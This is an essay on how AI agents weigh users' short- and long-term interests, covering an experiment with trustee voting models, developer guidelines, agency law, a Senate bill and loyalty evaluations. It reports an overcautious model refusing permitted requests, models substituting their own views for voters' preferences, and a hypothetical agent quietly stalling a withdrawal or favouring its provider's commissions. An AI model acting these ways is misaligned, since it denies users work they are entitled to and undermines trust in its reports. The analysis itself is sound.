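*From Delegates to Trustees* tested what happens when a language model acts as a trustee, weighing a person's short-term and long-term interests, rather than as a delegate, predicting their vote. The researchers, at MIT, used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on policy proposals on each person's behalf.

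The published results cover ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Each proposal had a roughly opposite counterpart. The researchers also asked each model whether it would support the proposal, without mentioning any voter, and treated the answer as the model's default.

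To vote as a trustee, a model scored the person's well-being from 0 to 100 if the proposal passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. The first formula uses one score for each of six five-year periods:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

This is exponential discounting with steps of five years. An α of 1 gives all 30 years equal weight, as temporal neutrality requires, and an α of 0.5 is equivalent to a discount rate of about 15% a year. The second formula uses only a short-term and a long-term score:

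U = α × u(short) + (1 − α) × u(long)

Here the scale for α is reversed, so 1 counts only the short term and 0 counts only the long term. An α of 0 goes well beyond neutrality, because it gives no weight to the person's near future. In both cases the trustee votes yes if U is higher when the proposal passes.

For example, Claude scored universal healthcare for Maria, a Republican arts manager who looks after elderly parents. If the proposal passed, it gave her 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term. If the proposal failed, it gave her 75 and 50. When only the short term counts (α = 1), the vote is no, by 75 to 55. When only the long term counts (α = 0), the vote is yes, by 70 to 50. The vote changes at α = 0.5. As a delegate, Claude predicted that Maria would vote no.

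On contested issues, weighting the long term moved most groups' votes towards the model's default. The table shows the share of votes that matched the default. The figures for groups of voters are averages over the four models.

| Model or group of voters | Delegate | Trustee weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
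| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 73 percentage points to 24, so the trustees removed much of the disagreement between the people they represented. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

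On issues where experts agree, votes generally moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and the share of Republican votes that matched expert opinion rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini was an exception. As a trustee, it voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97% of the profiles and to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them, so its scores probably reflect the wording more than anyone's interests.

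The improvement is hard to interpret because the models' defaults almost always matched the experts on these issues. A trustee that replaced each voter's opinion with its own would have produced the same shift. The experiment therefore can't show that thinking about the long term made the votes wiser.

It also changes two things at once. A delegate considers the voter's values, while a trustee considers her well-being as the model estimates it. GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance, would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it scored her well-being at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term if the pension passed, and at 50 and 40 if it failed. The trustee votes yes for Margaret at every value of α, so patience does not explain why its vote differs from the delegate's.

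Because GPT-4o invented the voters, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted real votes or whether the trustees served real interests. A poor conservative might well benefit from a policy they oppose, in which case part of the shift would be a correction rather than a bias. The researchers suggest asking real people whether they would endorse a trustee's reasoning. Voting also differs from personal finance because people often vote for what they think is right for the country.

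Even so, the experiment reveals a problem with low normative rates. The lower the rate, the more an agent's decision depends on forecasts of the user's distant well-being, where it has the least evidence and its own assumptions can have the most influence. A provider could set the right discount rate and still get biased decisions from biased forecasts. The researchers recommend telling users when a system acts as a trustee, and warn that widespread use of trustees could concentrate power in the companies that build the models.

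### What developers tell their models

In their published guidance on how their models should treat users, Anthropic and OpenAI both try to combine concern for users' interests with respect for their decisions. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, ask Anthropic's Claude models to consider a user's immediate desires and deeper goals, and to give appropriate weight to the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest." They warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment.

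Askell and colleagues let users decide matters within their own lives. If a user wants Claude to fix a software bug in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should do as the user asks. By analogy, an agent would explain the gain from waiting and then accept the $1,000. Askell and colleagues also allow users to rely on Claude in ways that the users would endorse on reflection. An agent could apply a similar test to a savings default by asking whether the user would approve of it after seeing how it affects their spending at different ages.

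The Model Spec is OpenAI's guidance for its models. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company explained that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions for everyone. It prefers a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can override. It also says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

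In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and acting with care. One reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models increasingly need to use judgment where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what a user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

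Both companies also ask their models to consider people other than the user. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. In the repair example, an agent that followed this guidance would presumably not give the tenant's loss less weight because the landlord is impatient.

These principles are fairly clear when a user has made an informed decision about their own money, but much less so when the user has only asked the agent to manage their savings. "Appropriate weight" for long-term flourishing could mean a discount rate of 5% or of zero. Without further instructions, a model will use a rate from its training, as GPT-5.2 seems to do when it recommends heavy saving.

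## What agency law requires, and how it would apply to AI agents

Courts have long had to decide what people owe to those they act for. In the United States, the standard summary of those decisions is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. Courts rely on it even though it is not a statute, and the rules differ little between states, as DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*.

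Under the Restatement, someone becomes an agent by agreeing with the principal to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent is then a fiduciary and must put the principal's interests first. Five of the Restatement's sections affect a choice between a sooner benefit and a later one, though no section mentions a discount rate. It is uncertain whether these five apply to AI agents, so it is easiest to start with a human agent.

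### Loyalty, obedience, care and information

Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, which rules out a discount rate that serves the agent. A travel agent who urges a client to spend now because a hotel chain pays a commission is disloyal, unless the client knew the material facts and consented. According to DeMott, an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal can't show any harm. So the travel agent would not escape liability by showing that the client would have booked the holiday anyway.

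The duty of loyalty does not determine which of the other rates an agent should use. One agent might apply a client's revealed rate of 40% out of respect for how the client lives, and another might apply 5% because they find a philosophical argument convincing. Both could sincerely be acting for the client's benefit. Using the agent's own rate isn't necessarily disloyal either, since a bookkeeper who discounts at 1% out of habit may gain nothing by it.

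Section 8.09 is more decisive because it requires an agent to stay within the authority the principal has given and comply with all lawful instructions. If the client says to take $1,000 today instead of $1,200 in a year, the agent must take it, whatever discount rate the agent thinks the client ought to have. An instruction also overrides the rate revealed by the client's past choices. If a client has taken the early payment ten times but now says to wait, the agent must wait.

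Many instructions leave the timing open. Section 2.02 gives an agent authority to do what the principal's words state or imply, and what is necessary to achieve the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances and the duty of loyalty.

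If a client says "Save what I can afford each month," and the agent knows this means "after the mortgage and one holiday a year," the agent should save what remains. If the agent doesn't know what the client means, the client's past spending, age, plans and any comments about retirement are evidence of what they want. The discount rate revealed by past spending therefore matters only as evidence. A normative rate matters only if a reasonable person would think that this client wants it. Most people would infer that someone who opens a pension wants enough to live on at 75, but few would infer that the client wants to care equally about every year of life.

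Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances, and more from an agent who claims special skill. Competent financial planners ask when a client will need the money. A planner would probably breach this duty by applying their usual 1% discount rate to a client's pension without asking, or by using a rate inferred from the client's choice of refrigerator. Ordinary care requires much less for a €5 refund.

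Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. For a large decision about timing, those facts would normally include the cost of acting early, any cheaper alternative, and any assumption about patience that changes the recommendation. DeMott notes that a principal can ask not to receive information of a particular type, so a client who already knows about a penalty can tell the agent to stop mentioning it.

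When a client gives different instructions at different times, the latest lawful instruction generally prevails. The test under section 2.02 is what the agent understands when it acts, and a principal may issue new instructions even if doing so breaks an earlier contract with the agent. DeMott concludes that agency law respects "time-inconsistent preferences" more than other areas of law may.

This is awkward for a user who wants an agent to lock money away and refuse later requests for it. The lock needs some other legal basis, such as a trust or a bank account whose terms forbid early withdrawals. DeMott describes how an auction house acts as the seller's agent but has some contractual rights outside that role, such as consulting an expert over the seller's objection. An AI provider could similarly try to write a lock into its terms. But the auction house uses its rights partly to protect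 itself from buyers' claims, and it isn't clear that a court would treat a lock meant only to protect the user the same way.

### Cashing out a retirement account

Suppose a competent 50-year-old American tells an agent to empty a $20,000 individual retirement account and spend the proceeds on a holiday. The user pays 22% income tax on the withdrawal, plus an additional 10% tax because they are under 59½, and is left with $13,600. If the money stays in the account until the user is 60 and earns 5% a year, it grows to $32,578, or $25,411 after income tax at the same rate. The example ignores inflation and state taxes.

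| Discount rate | Value today of leaving the money until 60 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed rate, 40% | $878 | Cash out for $13,600 |
| Agent's own rate, 1% | $23,004 | Leave it |
| Normative rate, 5% | $15,600 | Leave it |

The break-even rate is about 6.5%. At the normative rate, cashing out costs the user $2,000, which is exactly the additional tax.

A human agent should first tell the user about the two taxes, the $13,600 and the likely balance at 60. If the user has ordinary savings, the agent should point out that paying for the holiday from those would avoid both taxes. It should also disclose any commission on the holiday. If the user still wants to cash out, the instruction is lawful and the agent must carry it out. The agent can use the 5% rate in its explanation, but not to override the user's decision. It no longer needs the 40% rate to predict what the user would choose,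 because the user has now chosen.

The agent should ask for more than a bare "yes" if the original instruction was ambiguous. "Get me the money for Greece" might mean that the user wants this account emptied, or just $13,600 from any source. Under § 2.02, a reasonable agent would not choose the most heavily taxed source without asking.

An agent who can't bring themselves to carry out an instruction may resign, since either side can end the relationship at any time. But they have to tell the principal. DeMott explains that an agent who stops acting without saying so breaches the duty of loyalty. An AI agent that agreed to the withdrawal and then quietly let it stall, hoping the user would lose interest, would be doing worse than if it had openly refused.

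Impatience alone does not make a user incompetent. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. In the United States, a rule of FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, lets a firm hold a payment if it reasonably believes that somebody is financially exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or who has an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The initial hold can last up to 15 business days. The rule concerns exploitation, so a broker could not use it to stop a healthy 50-year-old from going to Greece.

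### When the principal cannot give instructions

If the user had advanced dementia, the agent could not inform them or take their instructions. Other bodies of law cover people who make decisions for someone in that position, or who manage property under terms someone else has set.

| Decision-maker | First standard | Limit or fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Agent under a power of attorney | The principal's reasonable expectations, as far as the agent actually knows them | The principal's best interest |
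| Conservator, who manages an incapacitated person's property | The decision the person would make if able | Best interest, if that decision is unknown or would do unreasonable harm |
| Trustee | The terms of the trust | Impartiality between beneficiaries |

Suppose the user signed a power of attorney in favor of their daughter before falling ill. Section 114 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which most states have adopted, sets out the order in the first row, and the power of attorney can't remove her duty to follow it. If her parent told her for years that this account was for a last trip to Greece, she has good reason to pay for the trip, even though leaving the money would be better at 5%. If she knows only that her parent spent freely, she knows less about what they expected her to do with this account. If she knows nothing relevant, she must consider her parent's best interest,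 including the cost of future care. She must also try to preserve any estate plan she knows of, if that is consistent with her parent's best interest, which could matter if the account names someone to inherit it.

The first standard in § 114 is therefore closer to the revealed rate than to a normative one, but it isn't the same as the revealed rate. A parent may express expectations in conversation that differ greatly from the rate implied by their purchases. Because the expectations must be "reasonable", the daughter also has grounds to disregard one that no sensible person would hold.

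Guardianship law has traditionally used two tests. Under substituted judgment, the guardian makes the decision the person would have made, and under the best-interest test, they make the one that is best for the person. The uniform guardianship act of 2017, which only a few states have adopted, combines the two. A conservator starts with what the person would decide, based on directions, preferences, values and past actions that the conservator knows or could reasonably find out. The conservator must depart from that decision if it would use up the resources needed to maintain the person's well-being and lifestyle, or would otherwise unreasonably harm them.

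Under this act, the conservator of a keen traveler with $600,000 in other savings should probably pay for the trip. If the $20,000 is all the person has, the conservator should probably refuse. The limit resembles a normative standard, but it is a minimum level of protection rather than a discount rate. A conservator could apply a person's 40% discount rate to every decision without ever reaching the limit.

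The two acts also differ in how much the decision-maker has to find out. The power-of-attorney act refers to expectations the agent "actually" knows, while the guardianship act includes those the conservator could reasonably discover. The difference is clear for a daughter with a box of old letters, but it nearly disappears for a program that can search 20 years of email in a few seconds.

A trustee, unlike an agent, doesn't take orders from the people who benefit. Suppose the $20,000 is in an ordinary trust that pays the user an income for life and then passes to a niece. The Uniform Trust Code requires the trustee to act impartially, with due regard to both their interests. Paying out everything for a holiday would leave the niece with nothing, so the trustee must refuse unless the terms of the trust allow it. Some states let a trustee pay out a fixed percentage of the trust's value instead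 of its income, and federal tax rules accept 3% to 5% a year as a reasonable division. The user would then get $600 to $1,000 in the first year.

Financial professionals usually have clients who can speak for themselves, so the rules emphasize asking the client. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, which covers brokers who make recommendations to ordinary investors, lists the customer's investment time horizon and need for ready cash among the facts a broker considers. The commission's 2019 guidance for investment advisers requires a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances, experience and goals, but mentions time horizon as a feature of the investment rather than of the client. In practice, an adviser could hardly understand a 50-year-old's goals without asking when they will need the money.

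In the retirement example, an adviser who believes that cashing out is a mistake should recommend against it, and may then carry out the client's decision. The duty is narrower if the client never asks for advice. DeMott cites a court ruling that when the client makes every decision in an account, the broker's fiduciary duties begin when the client places an order and end when the broker executes it. The court contrasted this broker with one who manages the account at their own discretion. An AI agent with standing permission to manage a user's savings looks much more like the second broker.

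### Who would owe these duties

A program can't currently owe anyone a legal duty. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) add the practical reason that software has no assets to pay for the harm it causes. They want the duty to fall on developers, who train the models, and deployers, who turn them into products.

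Legal scholars have nevertheless found agency law useful for describing what can go wrong. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it to analyze problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on systems that act very fast and whose reasoning is hard to interpret. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, compares implied authority in law with the problem of getting AI systems to act well on incomplete instructions. It finds that computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and disclosure. When choosing a discount rate, an agent could misread how long its user is willing to wait, or it could understand this and still be disloyal by favoring the provider.

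It is debatable whether a provider is already its users' agent under existing law. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to find that it is, because a principal must exercise direct control over the agent's actions. DeMott describes a weaker requirement, under which the principal needs only the right or power to control the agent, including by giving new instructions along the way. A user who can redirect or stop an AI agent seems to have that power over the software. It is harder to say whether the provider agreed to act for the user or only supplied a tool that the user operates.

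Providers' terms of service don't settle the matter either. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. They mostly used accuracy warnings and liability limits to leave users with the risk of relying on the product. OpenAI's business agreement expressly denies any agency relationship, while its consumer terms do not. But DeMott explains that a disclaimer fails if the rest of the agreement creates an agency relationship in substance. A company that advertises an agent to "manage your money for you" might therefore owe users more than its terms state.

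Some providers may already owe fiduciary duties under other laws. Automated investment services, or robo-advisers, that register as investment advisers owe clients the same basic duties as human advisers. A general-purpose AI assistant that recommends emptying a retirement account is harder to classify.

Even if the law put a duty of loyalty on companies, it would have to assign responsibility for a bad discount rate to a particular company or companies. The rate may come from a developer's training, and the deployer that sells the agent may never have measured it. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose placing the duty on both, which would at least give the deployer a reason to test the model and the developer a reason to answer questions about it.

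### How a provider's income could set the rate

A provider can influence a discount rate without choosing it. If the provider earns a 3% commission on travel and the user spends the $13,600 on a holiday, the provider gets $408. If it instead charges 0.25% a year on savings it manages and the user leaves the $20,000 alone, it collects roughly $630 over the ten years. So for the same user, a provider that earns the commission gains from an impatient agent, while one that charges the annual fee gains from a patient agent.

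A small bias of this kind would be hard to notice. An agent that valued the provider's $408 as highly as the user's money would recommend cashing out to anyone with a discount rate above 6.1%, instead of 6.5%. If it gave each dollar of commission ten times the weight of the user's money, the threshold would fall to 3.7%, and it would recommend cashing out even at the normative rate of 5%. To an outsider, this agent would seem to assume that the user was particularly impatient. A bias caused by the fee on savings would be even harder to recognize, because the agent would look prudent.

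The bias could also arise even if nobody instructs the agent to favor the provider. A company might keep whichever version of an agent brings in the most revenue in trials, and that version might describe holidays more warmly than pensions. A provider that charges a subscription instead of a commission still has an interest in continued use, so it might gain from an agent that spreads a task over several weeks, or that pleases the user today but leaves them worse off later.

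In their brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon's shopping agents as an example. In April 2025 Amazon launched "Buy for Me," which can buy products from other retailers' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of "Alexa for Shopping," which draws on a customer's shopping history. Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in its app and could steer them toward its advertising partners. Customers don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. The brief gives evidence of Amazon's incentive but doesn't show that its agent steers or harms anyone.

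Agents could also make sellers' pressure less effective. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) contrasts platforms that use agents to control what people do with independent agents that help people avoid manipulative designs and find better deals. An agent that ignores a countdown clock on a shopping site protects its user from one common source of impatience, but it should still buy the product tonight if the user wants it then.

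If a provider owed a duty of loyalty, agency law would prohibit it from secretly profiting from an agent's impatience or patience. A commission can be lawful with informed consent. Telling users "We earn 3% if you book" is useful but incomplete, because it doesn't show them how the commission changed the advice. Genasci Smith and colleagues make the same objection to relying on disclosure alone, since users may never see the options an agent rejected.

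### The AI AGENT Act

A bill before the US Senate would impose duties on AI agents. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarized it.

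*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the AI AGENT Act as giving agents a duty of loyalty and requiring them to act in users' best interest. Users could authorize agents to act for them on large online platforms, and providers would have to register those agents with the Federal Trade Commission. The June draft of the bill, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), counts a platform as large if it has more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Personal finance services can qualify, so the bill might cover an agent that withdraws money from a very large brokerage but not one that deals with a local credit union.

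Under the June draft, an agent may not access or manage a user's accounts in a way that

- benefits the agent to the detriment of the user,
- "will result in any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user," or
- is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

The agent must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. No contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive or limit these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine lists essentially the same duties in its summary of the introduced bill and also describes them as non-waivable.

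Two of these duties conflict when the user tells the agent to cash out the retirement account. The user directs the agent to withdraw $20,000, and the agent can foresee a $2,000 additional tax and a smaller income in old age. If those count as harm, the agent may not make the withdrawal, even if the user consents. But an agent that withdrew only part of the money, or moved it somewhere else, would depart from the user's directions.

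Whether the withdrawal is harmful depends on the discount rate. The user is $2,000 worse off at 5%, but far better off with the holiday at 40%. The draft does not define "harm," so a regulator enforcing this duty would have to judge the user's decision by some rate, perhaps without realizing it. A standard of zero pure time preference would classify much ordinary spending as foreseeable harm.

The wording may also favor agents that do nothing. The three prohibitions apply when an agent accesses or manages an account. An agent that refuses the whole request has arguably done neither, so it breaches none of them. The duty of prudent care might still require it to act, but a cautious provider would probably see refusal as safer. Under the Restatement, by contrast, an agent who disobeys a lawful instruction is in breach.

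The draft could be amended to say that a lawful cost isn't harm if the agent has explained it and the user has accepted it. A court might read the existing wording this way, reasoning that the user hasn't waived the duty but has shown that the withdrawal serves their purposes. But the draft rules out consent so broadly that this reading is uncertain, and an amendment would be safer. The drafters had good reason to be strict, since companies are skilled at getting people to click "I agree." An exception could therefore require the agent to give specific figures, such as the $13,600 and the $25,411, and to get a fresh confirmation for each large withdrawal. The draft already lets the FTC set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings because of their financial risks, so the agency could deal with retirement accounts separately.

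The ban on self-dealing also has a gap. It refers to benefits for the "custodial user agent," which the draft defines as software, but commissions go to the software's provider. The FTC would presumably interpret the ban to cover the provider, and the draft separately requires providers to take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents comply. Still, adding the words "or its provider" would be simple. The Restatement is broader, since it also prohibits an agent from using the principal's property or confidential information for a third party's purposes.

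The draft could also limit how an agent learns its user's discount rate. It lets an agent use personal data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and not for "behavioral profiling" or other secondary commercial purposes. Estimating a user's patience from years of purchases is a kind of profiling, but it is probably allowed if the agent uses the estimate only to serve that user, because the ban seems to target secondary uses. Selling the estimate to a lender, who could use it to design loans for impatient people, would clearly break the rule.

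The draft's standard of care differs slightly from the Restatement's. A court applying the Restatement would compare an agent with other agents in similar circumstances. If every popular AI agent recommended saving too much, as the three models in the lifetime-advice simulations appeared to, each provider could defend its agent by showing that the others gave the same advice. The draft avoids this problem by comparing the agent with a prudent person. A prudent person managing the money of a 62-year-old with $2 million would probably ask whether the client wanted to keep saving.

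Penalties could be large, because the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine. According to a plain-language summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the agency could also remove providers from its register for repeat violations. These penalties suit biased discount rates well, because a biased rate might affect millions of users but cost each of them too little to justify a lawsuit. However, Davis Wright Tremaine note that the bill does not say when an agent's actions legally bind the user, or who bears the loss if the agent misunderstands an instruction. For example, if an agent mistook "I'd love to spend it all in Greece" for an order and emptied the account, the bill would not settle who pays the tax.

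### Proposals and tests for loyal agents

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrower duty that would begin with regulated fields such as finance and health care. It would apply only while an agent acts with a user's delegated authority. Developers and deployers would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and keep it from favoring their own products at users' expense. They would need the user's informed consent to use data for anything other than carrying out the user's instructions. The agent would also need the user's express consent before taking certain high-stakes actions.

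The consent requirement suits the retirement case better than a ban on foreseeable harm, because the agent would have to stop before the withdrawal and let the user decide. It also fits the agent's duty to inform, since the agent could explain the taxes when it asks for consent. But the proposal covers only high-stakes actions. An agent that saves $200 a month too much never takes one, although the total over 30 years could be larger than the $20,000 account. A yearly review of the saving plan would guard better against that mistake.

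Greenwood suggests that providers don't have to wait for legislation, because they can promise specific behavior in their contracts. Many software companies already accept a limited agency role so that law firms can safely use their products, following *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended lawyer-client confidentiality to outsiders who help the lawyer as agents. A provider of consumer agents could likewise promise to disclose every commission and to follow a separate file in which the user sets spending limits and preferences. That file could also include instructions about time, such as "Never withdraw from my pension without showing me the tax first."

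To test whether a model would follow such a contract, Greenwood wrote duties and limits into the instructions of GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. The limits included a $200 maximum per transaction and a list of approved sellers (Apple and Amazon). The model responded to 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response matched the expected behavior.

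GPT-4o mini passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. In each of its seven failures, it refused a request that Greenwood considers within its authority. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it could only carry out transactions with certain sellers. It gave a similar reason for refusing to recommend a restaurant. The limits applied to purchases, but the model treated them as a complete list of what it was allowed to do.

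At least one of these refusals seems reasonable. A user asked for a credit report on "John Doe" to give to a bank, and the model declined on privacy grounds. Nothing in the request showed that John Doe had agreed. In another scenario, the model failed by refusing to recommend a project management tool, but any model would have struggled to pass because the expected response was to disclose a referral fee that the user's request never mentioned.

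The study's perfect scores are also limited evidence. In all 47 scenarios, the model passed a check for whether it gave users a chance to confirm or correct a transaction, but that total includes refusals, where there was no transaction to confirm. Only three scenarios contained a usable test of whether a commission influenced the recommendation. The model passed all three, but that is too few to show that an agent is loyal, and results from such an old model are weak evidence about current ones.

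Even so, the refusals suggest a risk in the AI AGENT Act. If strict duties in a prompt can make a model too cautious to price a used car, similar duties in a statute could lead providers to build agents that refuse to handle retirement accounts. Users with sensible reasons for an early withdrawal, such as avoiding eviction, would then have to manage without an agent's help.

The published examples concern prices, sellers, refunds and privacy, not whether to take a benefit sooner or later. To test an agent's loyalty on questions of timing, a tester could use three versions of the 50-year-old's account. The provider would earn nothing either way in the first, a commission on the holiday in the second, and a yearly fee on the savings in the third. The user's facts would stay the same, and the tester would run each version many times, since language models' financial advice varies from one attempt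 to the next. If the agent recommended the holiday more often when the provider earned a commission on it, the provider's income would be affecting the discount rate. In a second round, the user would hear the facts and repeat the instruction to cash out, and the tester would check whether the agent complied.

This test would catch an agent that responds to a commission mentioned in its instructions, but not a bias from training that is the same in all three versions. To find that bias, an auditor could compare the agent's advice with a discount rate the provider published in advance, or with the advice of agents whose providers make money differently.

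## Acting for several people, or for one person whose rate is unknown

A perfectly loyal agent can still be unsure which discount rate to apply. It may act for a couple who disagree about how soon to spend their joint savings, or for one user who has never mentioned the future and whose past choices fit both a low rate and a high one. The arithmetic is the same in both cases.

### Averaging discount factors

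Suppose the candidate rates are 2% and 20% a year. These are continuous rates, so a benefit t years away has a weight of e^(−rt). If the rates belong to two spouses, an agent that treats them equally gives half the weight to each spouse's valuation. If they are two guesses about one user, each with a 50% chance of being right, the agent takes the expected value. In both cases, the weight of a benefit t years away is

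D(t) = ½ × e^(−0.02t) + ½ × e^(−0.20t)

| Delay | Weight at 2% | Weight at 20% | Average weight | Combined yearly rate | Patient party's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.980 | 0.819 | 0.899 | 10.6% | 54% |
| 10 years | 0.819 | 0.135 | 0.477 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 30 years | 0.549 | 0.002 | 0.276 | 4.3% | Over 99% |
| 100 years | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.068 | 2.7% | Almost 100% |

The combined rate starts close to 11%, halfway between 2% and 20%, and falls toward 2%. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved that the combined rate always falls toward the lowest candidate rate when the uncertainty is about which long-run rate will apply. At any date, the rate for a short further delay is an average of the candidate rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor up to that date. After t years,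 the 20% rate's weight relative to the 2% rate's is e^(−0.18t), which approaches zero. Weitzman was writing about uncertain returns on capital and projects that last for centuries, but the effect is also large within one lifetime.

The combined rate declines only if the uncertainty persists, as Cropper, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Declining Discount Rates*. If a user's rate were drawn at random and independently each year as either 2% or 20%, the average weight after t years would be 0.899^t and the combined rate would stay at 10.6%. An agent whose user is patient one year and impatient the next therefore has no reason to plan as if the user were patient about distant years.

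The lowest rate also dominates less if people discount hyperbolically. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko proved in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) that the combined hyperbolic rate for distant dates is the harmonic mean of the candidate rates. If one party has k = 0.02 and the other k = 0.2, the combined rate is about 0.036. Their weights never differ by more than a factor of ten, so the more impatient party keeps at least an eleventh of the total.

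Giving the two spouses equal weight at the first moment favors the patient one overall, because that spouse cares about much more of the future. Summed over all time, the weights come to 1/0.02 = 50 for the patient spouse and 1/0.20 = 5 for the other. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, mention the alternative of scaling each person's weights so that the totals are equal. The impatient spouse then starts with ten-elevenths of the weight, and the combined rate is 18.2% over one year and 9.8% over thirty. An agent cannot tell from either spouse's choices which scaling is fair. Weitzman's argument has a similar weakness, since it relies on accepting any project with a positive expected value in today's money, a rule that Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, calls arbitrary.

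### Keeping the first day's weights or resetting them

Suppose the agent can take 1 unit of benefit now or 1.1 units in a year. If it weights the two spouses equally, the later benefit is worth 1.1 × 0.899 = 0.989 today, so it takes the unit now. If the same choice lies ten years ahead, 1 unit in year 10 is worth 0.477 today and 1.1 units in year 11 are worth 0.502, so the agent plans to wait. But if it resets the weights to 50% each when year 10 comes, the first calculation applies again and it takes the unit immediately. The agent abandons its plan even though the patient spouse has always preferred to wait and the impatient spouse has always preferred the earlier unit.

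The agent can avoid this reversal by keeping the first day's weights. That means letting each spouse's weight shrink at that spouse's own rate, so that by year 10 the patient one has 86% of the total. Waiting is then worth 1.053 and the plan stands. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, give the general formula:

weight of person i in year t = wᵢδᵢ^t / (w₁δ₁^t + w₂δ₂^t + …)

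Here wᵢ is person i's weight on the first day and δᵢ is their yearly discount factor. In the terms used earlier for Callender's argument, an average of different rates can't be stationary, so it must lack consistency or invariance. Keeping the first day's weights preserves consistency, and resetting them preserves invariance. A person who discounts exponentially has both, so we can't tell from individual choices which one a group should give up.

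The reversal is odder when the agent serves one user with an unknown rate, because that user would never reverse. Valued from today, a patient user gains 0.064 units by waiting in year 10, while an impatient one loses only 0.013, because an impatient user cares little now about anything in year 10. An agent that thinks the two equally likely therefore plans to wait. When year 10 arrives, the gain is 0.078 and the loss is 0.099, so an agent that still thinks the two equally likely takes the unit instead.

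Learning the user's rate removes the problem. A plan to find out before year 10 and then do what the user prefers is worth 0.509 today, compared with 0.502 for always waiting and 0.477 for always taking the unit. If the agent learns that the rate is 20% and drops its plan to wait, it isn't being inconsistent. *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014) makes the same distinction for governments, which are inconsistent only if they reverse a decision without new information. If the agent still knows nothing in year 10, resetting seems easier to defend for one user than for a couple, because the user will then bear any mistake in full and no second person loses by having been patient.

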